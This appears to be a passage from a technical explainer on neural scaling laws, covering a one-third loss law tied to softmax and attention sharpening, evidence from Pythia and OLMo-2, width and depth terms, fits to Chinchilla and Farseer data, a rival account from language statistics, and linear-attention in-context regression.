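A theorem in the same paper extends this to almost any loss. Let D(q, p) measure the difference between the student's probabilities q and the teacher's p. Suppose that D is zero only when they agree, stays finite when the teacher puts all its probability on one option, changes by no more than a fixed multiple of any change in q, and doesn't depend on the order of the options. Suppose also that the student is aligned and that ρ(0) is not zero. Then, for a cold student and a much colder teacher, the average of D scales as 1/β, up to constant factors, and its slope as 1/β².

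The proof reuses the near-tie argument. D is at most a fixed multiple of the probability the student assigns to options other than the top one, so inputs with clear gaps contribute almost nothing. A different choice of D changes the average contribution of near-tied inputs, and therefore the coefficient, but the fraction of inputs that are near-tied still shrinks as 1/β.

This is why the softmax's position doesn't affect the exponent. Once the later layers have converged, they are a fixed function that turns the gate's probabilities into a final loss, and this function acts as another D for the gate. If several softmaxes have to become sharp, each adds its own τ^(−1/3) term, and the interactions between them are smaller at late times.

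The theorem does not match the network exactly. The numbering of the options matters to later layers, because confusing two options causes more error when their value matrices differ more. This seems harmless, since each pair of options then has its own constant and the sum still falls as 1/β. However, near-ties between tokens with identical values would cause no error.

A more serious gap is that the derivation assumes the logits are proportional to one trained matrix, whereas in a real attention head they are proportional to the product of two, W_Q and W_K. Suppose both matrices keep their directions and grow in proportion to a number s, so that the coldness β is proportional to s². Under gradient flow, s grows at a rate proportional to (1/β²)(dβ/ds), which is proportional to 1/s³. Then s⁴ grows in proportion to τ, β grows as τ^(1/2), and the loss falls as τ^(−1/2). The exponent returns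 to 1/3 only if one of the two matrices accounts for most of the growth. In the run with a real attention head, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore used AdamW and started the student in alignment with the teacher, and both slopes were close to one third. The evidence for that exponent in real attention therefore comes more from simulations with a particular optimizer than from the derivation.

### The case for the output layer

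The theory in the February paper had a single softmax, so Liu and colleagues looked for the softmax's effects in the output layer of real models. They first checked whether next-token distributions are peaked enough to put models in the slow regime. They used 1.69, the loss floor that DeepMind's Chinchilla study fitted in 2022, as an upper limit on the entropy of these distributions (the average uncertainty about the next token). To produce a distribution with that entropy, 32,000 independent Gaussian logits need a coldness of about 6.87, which is above the slow regime's threshold of √(2 ln 32,000), or about 4.55. Any lower entropy would require a higher coldness.

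The margin is wide, but a language model's logits are neither independent nor Gaussian, so their standard deviation can't be compared directly with 4.55. The estimate instead shows that next-token distributions are as concentrated as those of a toy model in the slow regime.

The loss curves came next. Pythia is a family of open models from 2023, with sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and 154 published checkpoints for each. Liu and colleagues evaluated four sizes at 13 checkpoints on web text and fitted

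L = c/τ^α + floor

to the last 11, with c, α and the floor free for each model. The exponents came out close to 1/3; Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, give the range for four sizes as 0.31 to 0.37. After subtraction of the fitted floors, the curves of all four models fell on one line. A single power law in dynamic time explained 98% of the variation on logarithmic axes, against 93% for a power law in the number of steps. This supports τ as the right clock, at least for models that share a schedule shape and a batch size. OLMo-2, a family of open models with published checkpoints, gave similar results. In the September paper, its exponents are 0.35 for 1 billion parameters, 0.30 for 7 billion and 0.36 for 13 billion.

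In Pythia, the standard deviation of the output logits first grew with an exponent near 1/3, as predicted, but then levelled off while the loss kept falling along the same power law. Liu and colleagues attributed this to weight decay, which Pythia's developers had used heavily and which had produced the same pattern in the toy model.

That explanation is possible, but it makes it hard to test whether the output layer is the bottleneck. If both growing and constant output logits fit that hypothesis, measuring them provides no evidence for or against it.

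### What moved the suspicion to attention

The gate-head model suggests a simpler explanation for the same curve. Its output coldness also levels off while the loss keeps falling, because the output layer has converged but a softmax below it has not. Liu and Gore had mentioned attention distributions in June as an example of peaked distributions that a softmax must learn, and in September Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore measured them.

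At the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B, most heads in the later layers had lower attention entropy than Gaussian scores would have at the edge of the slow regime, averaged over context lengths up to 2,047 tokens. Some were far lower. The Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters showed the same pattern.

They also checked for near-ties. For most heads, the density of the gap between the two highest scores stayed above zero as the gap approached zero. The exceptions were early-layer heads with spread-out attention, which aren't candidates for the slow regime.

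The growth of the attention scores distinguishes between the two possible causes of the slowdown. Late in Pythia-12B's training, the standard deviation of the scores was still rising in the sharply focused heads, at roughly the rate τ^(1/3), while the output logits had stopped growing. Heads with more diffuse attention grew more slowly or levelled off. The smaller models again behaved similarly.

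The evidence so far is observational, so a head whose scores grow at the right rate may not be what keeps the loss from falling faster. The paper therefore adds an experiment that removes the output softmax from training. A randomly initialised copy of Pythia-160M learned to reproduce the logits of a trained Pythia-160M, with squared error as the loss. For the output layer, the theorem doesn't cover this loss, because the difference between two sets of logits can grow without limit while the probabilities hardly differ. An output layer alone would learn these logits exponentially fast from evenly spread inputs, so the slow tail should disappear if the output softmax were the only bottleneck.

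Over 79,000 steps, or about 41 billion tokens, the student's output coldness rose and then levelled off, while the coldness of at least one attention head, in the first layer, kept growing at close to the one-third rate. After the output coldness levelled off, the squared error also fitted a power law with an exponent near 1/3 above a floor. This is good evidence that the slow tail doesn't need the output softmax, but weaker evidence that attention causes it.

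Other work on small transformers also finds that attention learns late. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, trained a one-layer transformer to decide whether a string contains a certain symbol, which the model has to discover. When both layers trained together, the output layer singled out the symbol before attention did. They also proved that one gradient step on attention followed by full training of the output layer fails, but that the task becomes learnable if a step on the output layer comes first. Attending to the symbol helps only once the output layer responds to it. The result supports the order of events in the gate-head model. It doesn't bear on the exponent, because the attention scores in this task depend only on which symbol stands at a position, so a continuous range of near-ties can't arise.

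### How much weight the fits can bear

Every exponent quoted for a language model depends on the floor that the loss approaches, which nobody knows independently. A higher floor in the fit can be offset by a larger exponent. For example, suppose the reducible loss falls as x^(−1/4), from 1.00 to 0.38, while x grows 50-fold, which is about the span of dynamic time between Pythia's checkpoints at 2,000 and 79,000 steps. The curve 0.14 + 0.86 x^(−1/3) has nearly the same endpoints and differs from the first curve by less than 0.03 in between. A dozen checkpoints can distinguish these curves only if the real loss follows a simple power law very closely.

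Kühn and colleagues reran the Pythia analysis and confirmed the published curves and exponents. But they found that moving either end of the fitted range by a single checkpoint can change the exponent by considerably more than the statistical error of the fit. An exponent of 0.33 with an error bar of 0.01 from such a fit is therefore less precise than it looks. The agreement across model sizes and two model families is stronger evidence than any single exponent.

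It is still reasonable to include a floor, because a model of fixed size can't represent everything in its training text and the entropy of language also limits how low the loss can go. Kühn and colleagues built a simple example from many separate classification tasks, in which the k-th most common task has a frequency proportional to k^(−ν). Each task follows the one-third law once the student has trained on enough examples of it. The total error falls as t^(−1/3) or t^(−(1−1/ν)), whichever is slower, since new rare tasks keep appearing. For ν = 1.2 the exponent is only 1/6. If the student can represent only the most common tasks, its error approaches a floor, and the excess over the floor again falls as t^(−1/3). The one-third law and the older explanation from uneven frequencies can therefore both be right, about different parts of the loss.

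The choice of training period matters for the same reason. Liu and Gore cite a theory, based on the statistics of language, that gives exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 and agrees with early training. They suggest that it describes the period when the model's predictions are still fairly flat, and that the one-third law applies later. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore object that the data analysis behind the rival theory leaves out the floor. An independent estimate of the floor would help both sides.

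Kühn and colleagues used a different measure, Pythia's top-1 error, which is the share of positions where the model's most probable token is not the actual next token. This error depends on the order of the logits, not the model's confidence, so it tests the part of their theory that can't be tested with an aligned student. In their toy model the error falls as √η/τ^(1/3), where η is the current learning rate, so they plotted Pythia's error against τ/η^(3/2), which should give a slope of −1/3 even as the learning rate changes. A power law plus a floor fit the data well over checkpoints 2,000 to 79,000. The exponent for the 12-billion model was compatible with 1/3, and those for two smaller models were slightly steeper, for unknown reasons.

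They call this clock heuristic for Pythia, whose developers used an adaptive optimizer and weight decay. The measurement also can't show whether attention or the output layer causes the slowdown, because improving either one changes which token ranks first.

The evidence on attention also has weak points. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore compared the growth of the attention scores with a line of slope 1/3 but did not fit the slope. Plain gradient flow would give a slope of 1/2 if both the query and key matrices grow, and a fit with an error bar is needed to tell how firmly the data exclude that value.

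They also didn't measure how much of the loss the growing heads account for. According to the theory, a single sharp head is enough to eventually give the total loss a τ^(−1/3) tail, but whether the tail is visible depends on its coefficient. A head that contributes a thousandth of the reducible loss can't set the slope of the loss curve over the range observed so far.

This matters most for OLMo-2. In its 13-billion-parameter model, the heads in later layers are at most slightly below the entropy line. The clearest candidates are in early layers, and the paper follows one in layer 1, whose scores do grow at about the expected rate. Yet the loss exponent is the same as in Pythia, where a large share of the later heads are deep in the slow regime. Attention could still be responsible in both families, because in the theory the exponent doesn't depend on the number of slow heads. But the few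 candidate heads in OLMo-2 would have to contribute enough of the loss.

Uneven inputs could also explain the result of the squared-error experiment, because they can produce a power law without a softmax. In the linear model of Liu and colleagues, when the variance of the inputs along the i-th direction falls as i^(−a), with a above 1, the squared error falls with exponent (a − 1)/a, which is 1/3 for a = 1.5. The vectors inside a language model are not evenly spread, so they could cause a slow tail in the squared error. The growing attention head makes the softmax explanation more likely, but this evidence comes from one head in one run of a model with 160 million parameters. The experimenters also fitted the power law only to the checkpoints after the output layer had levelled off, and they chose that point by eye.

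Pythia's logits and the squared-error run seem to be fairly strong evidence that the output layer is not the only bottleneck. Attention is a plausible bottleneck, but the evidence for it is mostly correlational.

### What to measure in a current model

Pythia and OLMo-2 are dense models, in which every weight takes part in processing every token. OLMo-2 uses query-key normalisation and Pythia doesn't, a difference that bears directly on the mechanism. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the technique as common in modern models, including OLMo 3 and Qwen 3. It rescales every query and key to a standard length, then applies learned gains that are the same for all tokens, before the model takes their product. Growing attention scores can destabilise training, and the technique is meant to stop that growth.

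Suppose a head has queries and keys with 128 entries and all gains equal to one. After normalisation each vector has length √128, so with the usual division by √128 every score lies between −11.3 and 11.3. The coldness can't exceed 11.3 either. This rules out the simplest way for scores to grow, which is for queries and keys to get longer and longer. Scores can still grow in other ways, as they do in the layer-1 head in OLMo-2. A head can sharpen below the limit by turning its queries towards the right keys, and the gains can raise the limit.

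Closing that route barely changed the loss in the comparison by Tao and colleagues, which suggests that it is not essential. The final training loss with and without normalisation was the same at 760 million parameters (2.79), and 2.24 against 2.25 at 7 billion. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) found that several ways of limiting the scores performed similarly at a low learning rate, with query-key normalisation marginally ahead. *QK-Normed MLA* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared normalisation with clipping, which shrinks the query and key weights whenever a score exceeds a threshold, in models with 400 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Normalisation kept the scores in a lower range and gave the lower loss throughout.

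These results don't rule out attention as the cause of the slowdown. A score of 11 is enough to single out one token among thousands, so a head can be very sharp within the limits. Final losses are also weak evidence about exponents, and these studies did not track the coldness of each head against dynamic time. They do show that models reach the same loss with far less room for their attention scores to grow, and a theory that attributes the slow fall of the loss to that growth has to explain this result.

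The measurement that counted against the output layer could also test the attention explanation. It would record the coldness of every head, gains included, alongside the loss in a current model with query-key normalisation and enough saved checkpoints. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore reported the growth of only one head in OLMo-2. If all heads level off while the reducible loss continues to fall as τ^(−1/3), growing attention scores can't be the cause. Defenders of the attention explanation could still appeal to rotation, as Liu and colleagues did for the output layer, but they would need a way to measure it.

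Confirming that attention limits the model requires an intervention on attention itself, since continued growth of the scores would not be enough, for the reasons above. The aligned-student theory suggests an intervention that needs no training. In that theory, doubling the dynamic time multiplies a head's coldness by 2^(1/3), or 1.26, and lowers its share of the loss by 21%. If the growing heads lack only coldness, multiplying their scores by 1.26 at a late checkpoint should have the same effect. If these heads also account for most of a reducible loss of 0.3, the loss should drop by up to 0.06, which is easy to detect. If the loss doesn't change or rises, either the heads matter little or they still point in the wrong direction, and in both cases the growth of their scores isn't what limits the model.

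The same test works for every other softmax in the network. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, usually using a softmax. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore expect such models to keep the one-third exponent because the router may also become a bottleneck. Their results with sigmoid gates suggest that the gated MLPs in many recent models could become bottlenecks too. Rescaling heads, routers, MLP gates and output logits one group at a time, at several model sizes, would show how much of the remaining loss each group accounts for.

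## Predicting loss from training time, size and data

More training can't remove the errors a model makes because it is too small, so a loss forecast needs laws for size as well as the one-third law for training time. In June 2026 Liu and Gore combined three laws into one formula:

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀.

The width m is the length of each token's vector, the depth ℓ is the number of layers, and L₀ is the floor on the loss. Liu and Gore propose that the data and the details of the architecture affect only the coefficients, while the exponents stay fixed at 1/3, 1 and 1. They call this hypothesis neural scaling universality.

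Scaling studies usually report the number of training tokens D rather than τ. When a model sees each token once, D is proportional to τB/η, where B is the batch size and η the peak learning rate. If B and η are the same in every run, D is proportional to τ and the first term becomes c_D/D^(1/3). In practice, both tend to grow with D. If B grows as D^0.4 and η as √B, τ grows only as D^0.8 and the loss falls as D^(-0.27). Liu and Gore expect good tuning to keep D and τ nearly proportional. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) provides separate evidence for the exponent for D. No single exponent described the loss curves of models trained with Adam, but the optimal scaling with data still had an exponent of 1/3.

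### Why the loss might fall as one over the width

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 2,000 must distinguish 50,000 output vectors in a space that can hold only 2,000 perpendicular ones. It can if the vectors overlap slightly, an arrangement researchers call superposition.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies the loss caused by the overlaps in a small network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input has n features, and feature i is active with a probability proportional to 1/i^α. A matrix W compresses the n values into m numbers, with m much smaller than n, and the same matrix expands them again. Row i of W is the vector that represents feature i. The experiments control the amount of superposition by having the optimizer either shrink the rows towards zero or pull them towards length one.

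With little superposition, the network represents roughly the m most frequent features and drops the others. The loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. For α above 1, this total falls as m^(−(α−1)), where the exponent depends only on how feature frequencies are distributed in the data.

With strong superposition, every feature has a vector, and the errors come from interference. When feature j is active, the reconstruction of feature i picks up the overlap W_i · W_j, and the loss contains its square. Geometry limits how small the overlaps can be. Among ν unit vectors in m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

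√((ν − m)/(m(ν − 1))),

which approaches 1/√m when ν is much larger than m. Squared overlaps of about 1/m give a loss proportional to 1/m, whatever the frequencies of the features. Doubling the width halves it.

This independence from the data has a limit. Only about m²/2 vectors can have overlaps that small, and in the simulations the exponent followed the rule max{1, 2(α − 1)}, so it rose above 1 once α exceeded 1.5. Token frequencies in text have α close to 1, well inside the range where the exponent is 1. Liu, Liu and Gore observed this rule but did not solve their model, and they can explain its two extremes but not the point where it switches between them.

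They also examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap between rows of the output matrix fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, and a fit to the loss gave a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. The overlaps are good evidence of superposition, but the loss exponent is weaker evidence about the effect of width because the wider models in these families are usually deeper too.

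In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) exactly solved a model that predicts each token from the previous one through fixed random embeddings of limited width. Token frequencies follow Zipf's law, so they fall as a power of the token's rank. The loss depends on the width, the vocabulary size and the Zipf exponent, and the predicted curves closely match experiments on two text datasets. Because the embeddings are random rather than trained, the result doesn't refute the 1/m law for trained models, but it does show that a width bottleneck alone doesn't make the loss insensitive to word frequencies.

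### Why the loss might fall as one over the depth

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, considered three ways a model might use extra layers. Later layers could build more abstract features from those of earlier layers. The layers could also be small steps along a smooth path, as in the numerical solution of a differential equation. Or many layers could make similar, noisy estimates of the same correction, so that their errors partly cancel.

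The last two possibilities lead to different exponents. With averaging, ℓ layers each contribute an independent error of size 1/ℓ, so the total error is about √ℓ × 1/ℓ = 1/√ℓ. The loss is quadratic in this error, so it falls as 1/ℓ. If the layers instead take steps along a smooth path, each step has an error of order 1/ℓ². Independent errors of that size add up to about ℓ^(−3/2), and the loss falls as 1/ℓ³. Doubling the depth would therefore halve the depth term under averaging and divide it by eight in the smooth case.

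Both cases appeared in a teacher-student experiment with residual MLP networks without attention. The teacher had 128 layers and the students had 6 to 48. When all the teacher's layers shared weights, its path was smooth, and for a fairly flat output distribution the students' depth exponent rose from about 1 early in training to about 3 at the end. The exponent stayed near 1 when each teacher layer had its own random weights.

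The toy model therefore allows either exponent, and the choice of 1 rests on measurements of language models. In Pythia-410M, 99.6% of tokens received similar small updates from nearly all the middle layers. Across the Pythia family, the average update per layer shrank roughly in inverse proportion to depth, which doesn't suggest that deeper models add new levels of abstraction. Successive updates also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which a smooth path would not produce. These measurements match the students that averaged. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that they are also compatible with groups of layers that do different jobs and average only within each group.

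*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) connects the averaging to softmax attention. The model received a list of labelled inputs and had to output the average label of the two inputs most similar to a query. With softmax attention, the loss above its plateau fell approximately as 1/ℓ for every input spectrum tested, whereas linear attention can produce depth exponents that depend on the spectrum. The paper also splits the loss exactly into an error shared by all layers and a remainder divided by ℓ. But in the main experiments every layer read the same unchanged context and the model averaged the layers' outputs, so the layers formed an ensemble by design. Variants in which the layers also update the context showed similar signs of 1/ℓ scaling, but the paper gives no theory to explain them.

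### What the formula implies for shape and compute

A transformer has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters, not counting the embeddings. Doubling the width costs four times the parameters, and doubling the depth only twice. Minimising c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ at fixed N gives

m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ).

At this ratio the width term is twice the depth term, and their sum is c_N/N^(1/3), where c_N = 3^(4/3) c_m^(2/3) c_ℓ^(1/3). The width and depth laws, each with an exponent of 1, thus combine into a model-size law with an exponent of 1/3.

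Liu and Gore fitted the coefficients to losses from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments and found c_m = 381, c_ℓ = 2.98, c_D = 1,084 and L₀ = 1.785. The best ratio of width to depth is then 381/5.96, or about 64, but the exact ratio has little effect on the loss. GPT-3 has a width of 12,288 and 96 layers, a ratio of 128. By this formula, that ratio raises the reducible loss of a model trained with the ideal amount of data by 3%. Liu and Gore say the increase is under 5% for ratios from about 20 to 180, although their published coefficients give closer to 7% at both ends of that range.

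Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations. For a fixed C, the sum c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3) is smallest when its two terms are equal, so D/N = (c_D/c_N)³. Data should therefore grow in proportion to parameters, at about 36 tokens per parameter with these coefficients. The training, width and depth terms are then in the ratio 3:2:1. Since N and D both grow as √C, the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6). The table shows this calculation for two models of the ideal shape.

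| | 40 layers | 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 2,560 | 5,120 |
| Parameters | 3.1 billion | 25 billion |
| Training tokens | 115 billion | 916 billion |
| Arithmetic operations | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| Training term | 0.223 | 0.112 |
| Width term | 0.149 | 0.074 |
| Depth term | 0.075 | 0.037 |
| Predicted loss, with floor | 2.23 | 2.01 |

The larger model has half the reducible loss but takes 64 times the compute, because it has eight times as many parameters and trains on eight times as many tokens. Doubling the compute lowers the reducible loss by only 11%. If the exponents are fixed, engineers can improve on this only by lowering the coefficients or by changing the architecture enough that the three mechanisms no longer apply. Cutting all three coefficients by 10% would reduce the loss by the same amount as using 88% more compute.

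### Fits to Chinchilla and Farseer

The Chinchilla data consist of 245 losses that other researchers reconstructed from DeepMind's 2022 publication. Liu and Gore dropped the ten runs with the least data, reasoning that the late-training law doesn't yet apply to them. When they let the exponents vary, they got 0.87 ± 0.06 for width, 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth and 0.34 ± 0.01 for data. The margin on the depth exponent is wide but excludes the smooth-path value of 3.

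The other error margins look too narrow. In February, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues had fitted the same form to about 200 points from the same experiments and found exponents of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The two data exponents differ by four times the stated error, so the choice of runs affects the fit more than statistical noise does.

Farseer, a model family from 2025, is a useful second test because a different group designed and trained it. Its width is exactly proportional to its depth, so it can test the combined size law but can't separate the width and depth terms. After removing the 80 highest of 404 losses, Liu and Gore found exponents of 0.30 ± 0.01 for size and 0.349 ± 0.009 for data. Both are near 1/3, though the size exponent is about three standard errors below it. For both families, they removed the number of runs that gave the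 smallest error bars on the coefficients.

They also sorted the runs into groups of similar compute, C, and found the best model size in each. It grew as C^0.51 for Chinchilla and C^0.52 for Farseer, against a theoretical C^0.5, and the best loss followed C^(−1/6). This check is only partly independent, because the curves they fitted to find these optima already contained the two one-third exponents. For a more independent check, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted the Chinchilla losses with a small neural network that assumes no power law. The best loss fell with a compute exponent of 0.16, close to 1/6, and the best model size and amount of data grew as C^0.48 and C^0.50.

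None of these results was predicted before it was measured. All the models existed before June 2026, and the Chinchilla study had already recommended increasing data in proportion to parameters. The theory gives the time exponent without fitting. The width exponent follows from geometry and the assumption of strong superposition, while the depth exponent was chosen using measurements on language models. The coefficients and the floor are fitted, so the numbers calculated from them, including the ratio of 64, also depend on the fit.

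The ideal number of tokens per parameter is especially sensitive to the fitted constants because it depends on the cube of c_D/c_N. When Liu and Gore fitted the same 235 Chinchilla losses with a single size term instead of separate width and depth terms, c_N rose from 327 to 374 and the ideal number fell from 36 to 24. It is 21 for Farseer and 60 ± 38 for Pythia. The formula fits past runs well, but it has not yet been used to predict a model's loss before the model was trained.

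Barkeshli and colleagues also question whether any formula with one data exponent is adequate. They fitted the Chinchilla losses separately for each model size and found data exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41. These separate curves had about a sixth of the squared error of the usual formula, which has one term for size and one for data. Part of the improvement is because the separate curves have more free parameters, but the neural network also did nearly twice as well on runs left out of the fit.

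### The case for exponents inherited from language

The older explanation attributes power laws in the loss to power laws in the data. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, derived this for a network with fixed random features and a trained linear readout. They assumed that the variance of the data along the k-th strongest direction falls as k^(−(1+a)). A network with N features can capture roughly the first N directions. The variance it misses is the sum over the remaining directions, which is proportional to N^(−a), so the exponent in the data determines the exponent in the loss. The loss also falls this way with the number of training examples. If the power law in the data ends at some direction, the loss levels off.

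In this model too, it is best to increase parameters and data in equal proportion, so the success of that rule for language models doesn't favour either explanation.

A linear model is very different from a transformer, and for years nobody could calculate the exponent for a real model from measured properties of text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) did so in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, using two measurements. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which they describe as n^(−β). The other is how much the uncertainty about the next token drops when a predictor sees the previous n tokens. They assume that the gap between this uncertainty and its limit shrinks as n^(−γ).

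Their argument is that a model can use a distant token only if the training data reveal its influence. In a dataset of P tokens, random sampling produces spurious correlations of size about 1/√P. True correlations at distance n stand out only if n^(−β) is larger, which holds up to

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β)).

If the model quickly learns to use everything within this horizon, the remaining loss comes from what lies beyond it. Substituting n* into n^(−γ) gives

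reducible loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, the measured values are β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325, which give an exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. Doubling the horizon takes 3.4 times the data and lowers the reducible loss by 20%. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141 ± 0.025. Halving the reducible loss would take about 42 times the data for TinyStories and 137 times for WikiText, compared with 8 times under the one-third law.

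Cagnetta and colleagues then trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on datasets of different sizes, along with LLaMA-style models on TinyStories. The loss curves agreed with the predicted exponents over most of the range where the theory should apply. They also tested the mechanism behind the exponent. If a context of n tokens becomes useful at a data size proportional to n^(2β), the learning curves for predictions from 1, 2, 3 or more previous tokens should coincide after rescaling by powers of n. The rescaled curves nearly coincided on both datasets.

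This is a stricter test than fitting exponents to a loss curve, because β comes from counting token pairs and involves no neural network. The measurement of γ is less independent, because nobody can count all long contexts directly. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated the uncertainty from the losses of models trained on the most data. Other architectures gave consistent values of γ, which suggests that it is a property of the text.

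There are two reasons for caution about larger models. First, the horizon reached only a few tens of tokens in these experiments, far below the contexts of current models. Second, the fits for γ and the comparison with the loss curves both leave out the floor. Barkeshli and colleagues found that omitting the floor changed the size exponent of the Pythia models by nearly a factor of two. If including a floor doubled γ for TinyStories, the predicted data exponent would rise from 0.185 to 0.37, close to the rival theory's 0.333. Omitting the floor could therefore explain part of the disagreement between the two theories.

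### Power laws from data without them

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data must contain power laws for the loss to follow one. They trained two-layer transformers on random walks over a graph with 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 randomly placed edges. Each node is a token, and the next token is a random neighbour of the current one. The node frequencies and the correlations along the walk follow no power law. The loss still fell as a power law, with an average exponent of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. A power law fitted the loss far better than an exponential.

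Uneven frequencies are therefore not the only possible source of power-law learning. The results also count against treating the exponents as fixed, because they changed when Barkeshli and colleagues made the data more like language.

| Training data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks on the graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text from a table of word-pair frequencies | 0.98 | 0.55 |
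| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The random walks are a poor test of the one-third law because all the possible next nodes are equally likely, while the derivation requires near-ties of every size. That defence is harder to make for the other rows, where the probabilities vary widely. Liu and Gore could still reply that two-layer models trained for a short time haven't reached the late regime, but they would then need an independent way to tell when a model has reached it.

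The parameter exponent also varied with the training method. For two-layer models trained on natural language, it was about 0.35 with standard settings and about 0.5 with μP, a scheme that changes how initial weights and learning rates depend on width. The comparison is preliminary because batch size and context length also differed between these experiments. If the difference holds at larger scale, the architecture and the broad character of the data don't alone determine the exponent.

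### Ways in which both accounts could be right

Liu and Gore's suggestion that the two accounts describe early and late training fits the order in which the two exponents appear in large models. It doesn't fully explain the results of Cagnetta and colleagues, who trained a separate model for each dataset size, with performance limited by data rather than compute. A model trained thoroughly on a small dataset isn't the same as an early checkpoint of a model trained on a large one. The first is limited by how much information its data contains about distant tokens, and the second by how long it has trained. Both limits could apply to the same model, in which case the one whose contribution to the loss falls more slowly would dominate.

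Kühn and colleagues give an explicit example of such a combination, with many classification tasks whose frequencies fall as k^(−ν). If ν is above 3/2, the common tasks dominate and the total error follows the one-third law, but below 3/2 the rare tasks mask it.

For ν = 1.2, halving the total error takes 64 times as many examples, but halving the error on any one task the model has begun to learn takes only 8 times as many. An exponent well below 1/3 is therefore no evidence against the softmax mechanism. Measuring the error separately for common and rare tasks would reveal the mechanism.

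The same calculation creates a problem for the combined formula. A student that can represent only the k_max most common tasks has a loss floor proportional to k_max^(−(ν−1)). With ν = 1.2, halving this floor takes 32 times as many tasks, so for the floor to fall as 1/m, the number of tasks a model can represent would have to grow as the fifth power of its width. Otherwise the exponent of the size term depends on the data, even if the exponent of the time term doesn't. Kühn and colleagues' model has no width, so it doesn't determine how capacity grows with width, but defending the one-third time law in this way means the 1/m law may fail.

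### An experiment to separate them

The two accounts disagree most clearly about repeated data. Liu and Gore regard pre-training as limited by the number of optimization steps, so once a dataset is large and varied enough, further passes over it should keep lowering the loss along τ^(−1/3). According to Cagnetta and colleagues, P tokens reveal correlations only up to a certain distance, and additional passes can't extend that distance. An experiment could train the same large model on several dataset sizes, with one, two, four or more passes over each. Plotting the loss against both τ and the number of unique tokens would show which one limits the loss.

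The text should come from an artificial language whose entropy can be calculated, so that the minimum loss doesn't have to be fitted. Hierarchical grammars are suitable because experimenters can control β and γ separately. Suppose two such languages have γ/(2β) equal to 0.15 and 0.30, and both produce sharp next-token distributions with many near-ties. If the data increases a hundredfold in single-pass training, the language-statistics account predicts that the reducible loss falls to 50% of its starting value in the first language and 25% in the second. If the exponents are instead fixed across languages, the training part of the loss falls to 22% in both, and only the coefficients differ.

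Width and depth need a similar test, with each varied while the other stays fixed. Most existing model families are unsuitable because they scale the two together. Changing the token frequencies at several widths would show whether the width exponent stays at 1. Recording the loss separately for common and rare tokens would show whether they follow different laws, which can't be seen from the average loss.

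## Attention without softmax: learning from examples in the prompt

The theories described so far concern how fast the loss falls, not what a model learns to do. Theorists have also solved models of one particular ability, in-context learning. A language model that reads a few English sentences with their Italian translations can often translate the next sentence, although its weights stay the same. The solvable version of this ability replaces translation with linear regression and softmax attention with linear attention. (Some efficient architectures also use linear attention, but to save compute.)

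### Linear regression inside a prompt

Each prompt contains N pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), and a query x_q whose y is missing. Each x is a random vector with d entries. Within a prompt, every y equals w · x, sometimes with a little noise, where w is a hidden "task vector". A new prompt usually has a new w, so the model has to infer w from the pairs. Training minimises the squared error of the predicted y for x_q.

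Suppose a linear attention head reads its keys and queries from the x part of each token and its values from the y part. Its answer is then

ŷ = bᵀ Γ x_q, with b = (1/N) Σ y_i x_i.

The d × d matrix Γ combines the head's query, key and value weights, and b contains everything the head extracts from the examples. The head's answer is linear in Γ, so the squared error is quadratic in Γ, and finding the best Γ is itself a linear regression with a closed-form solution. A softmax would put Γ inside an exponential for every example and again in the denominator, and the best weights would no longer have a closed-form solution.

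### One layer as one step of gradient descent

Take a prompt with w = (2, −1) and the query x_q = (2, 1), so that the correct answer is 3.

| Example x | y | Score x · x_q |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3 |

If Γ is the identity matrix, the head multiplies each y by its score and averages the products, which gives (4 − 1 + 3)/3 = 2.

Gradient descent can also fit a rule u to the same three examples without attention. The loss is Σ(y_i − u · x_i)²/(2N), and u starts at zero, where the gradient is −b. Here b = (1, 0), so one step with a learning rate of 1 gives u = (1, 0), which predicts 2 for the query, the same answer as the attention head. The two calculations agree for every prompt because both give b · x_q. A learning rate of η corresponds to Γ = ηI.

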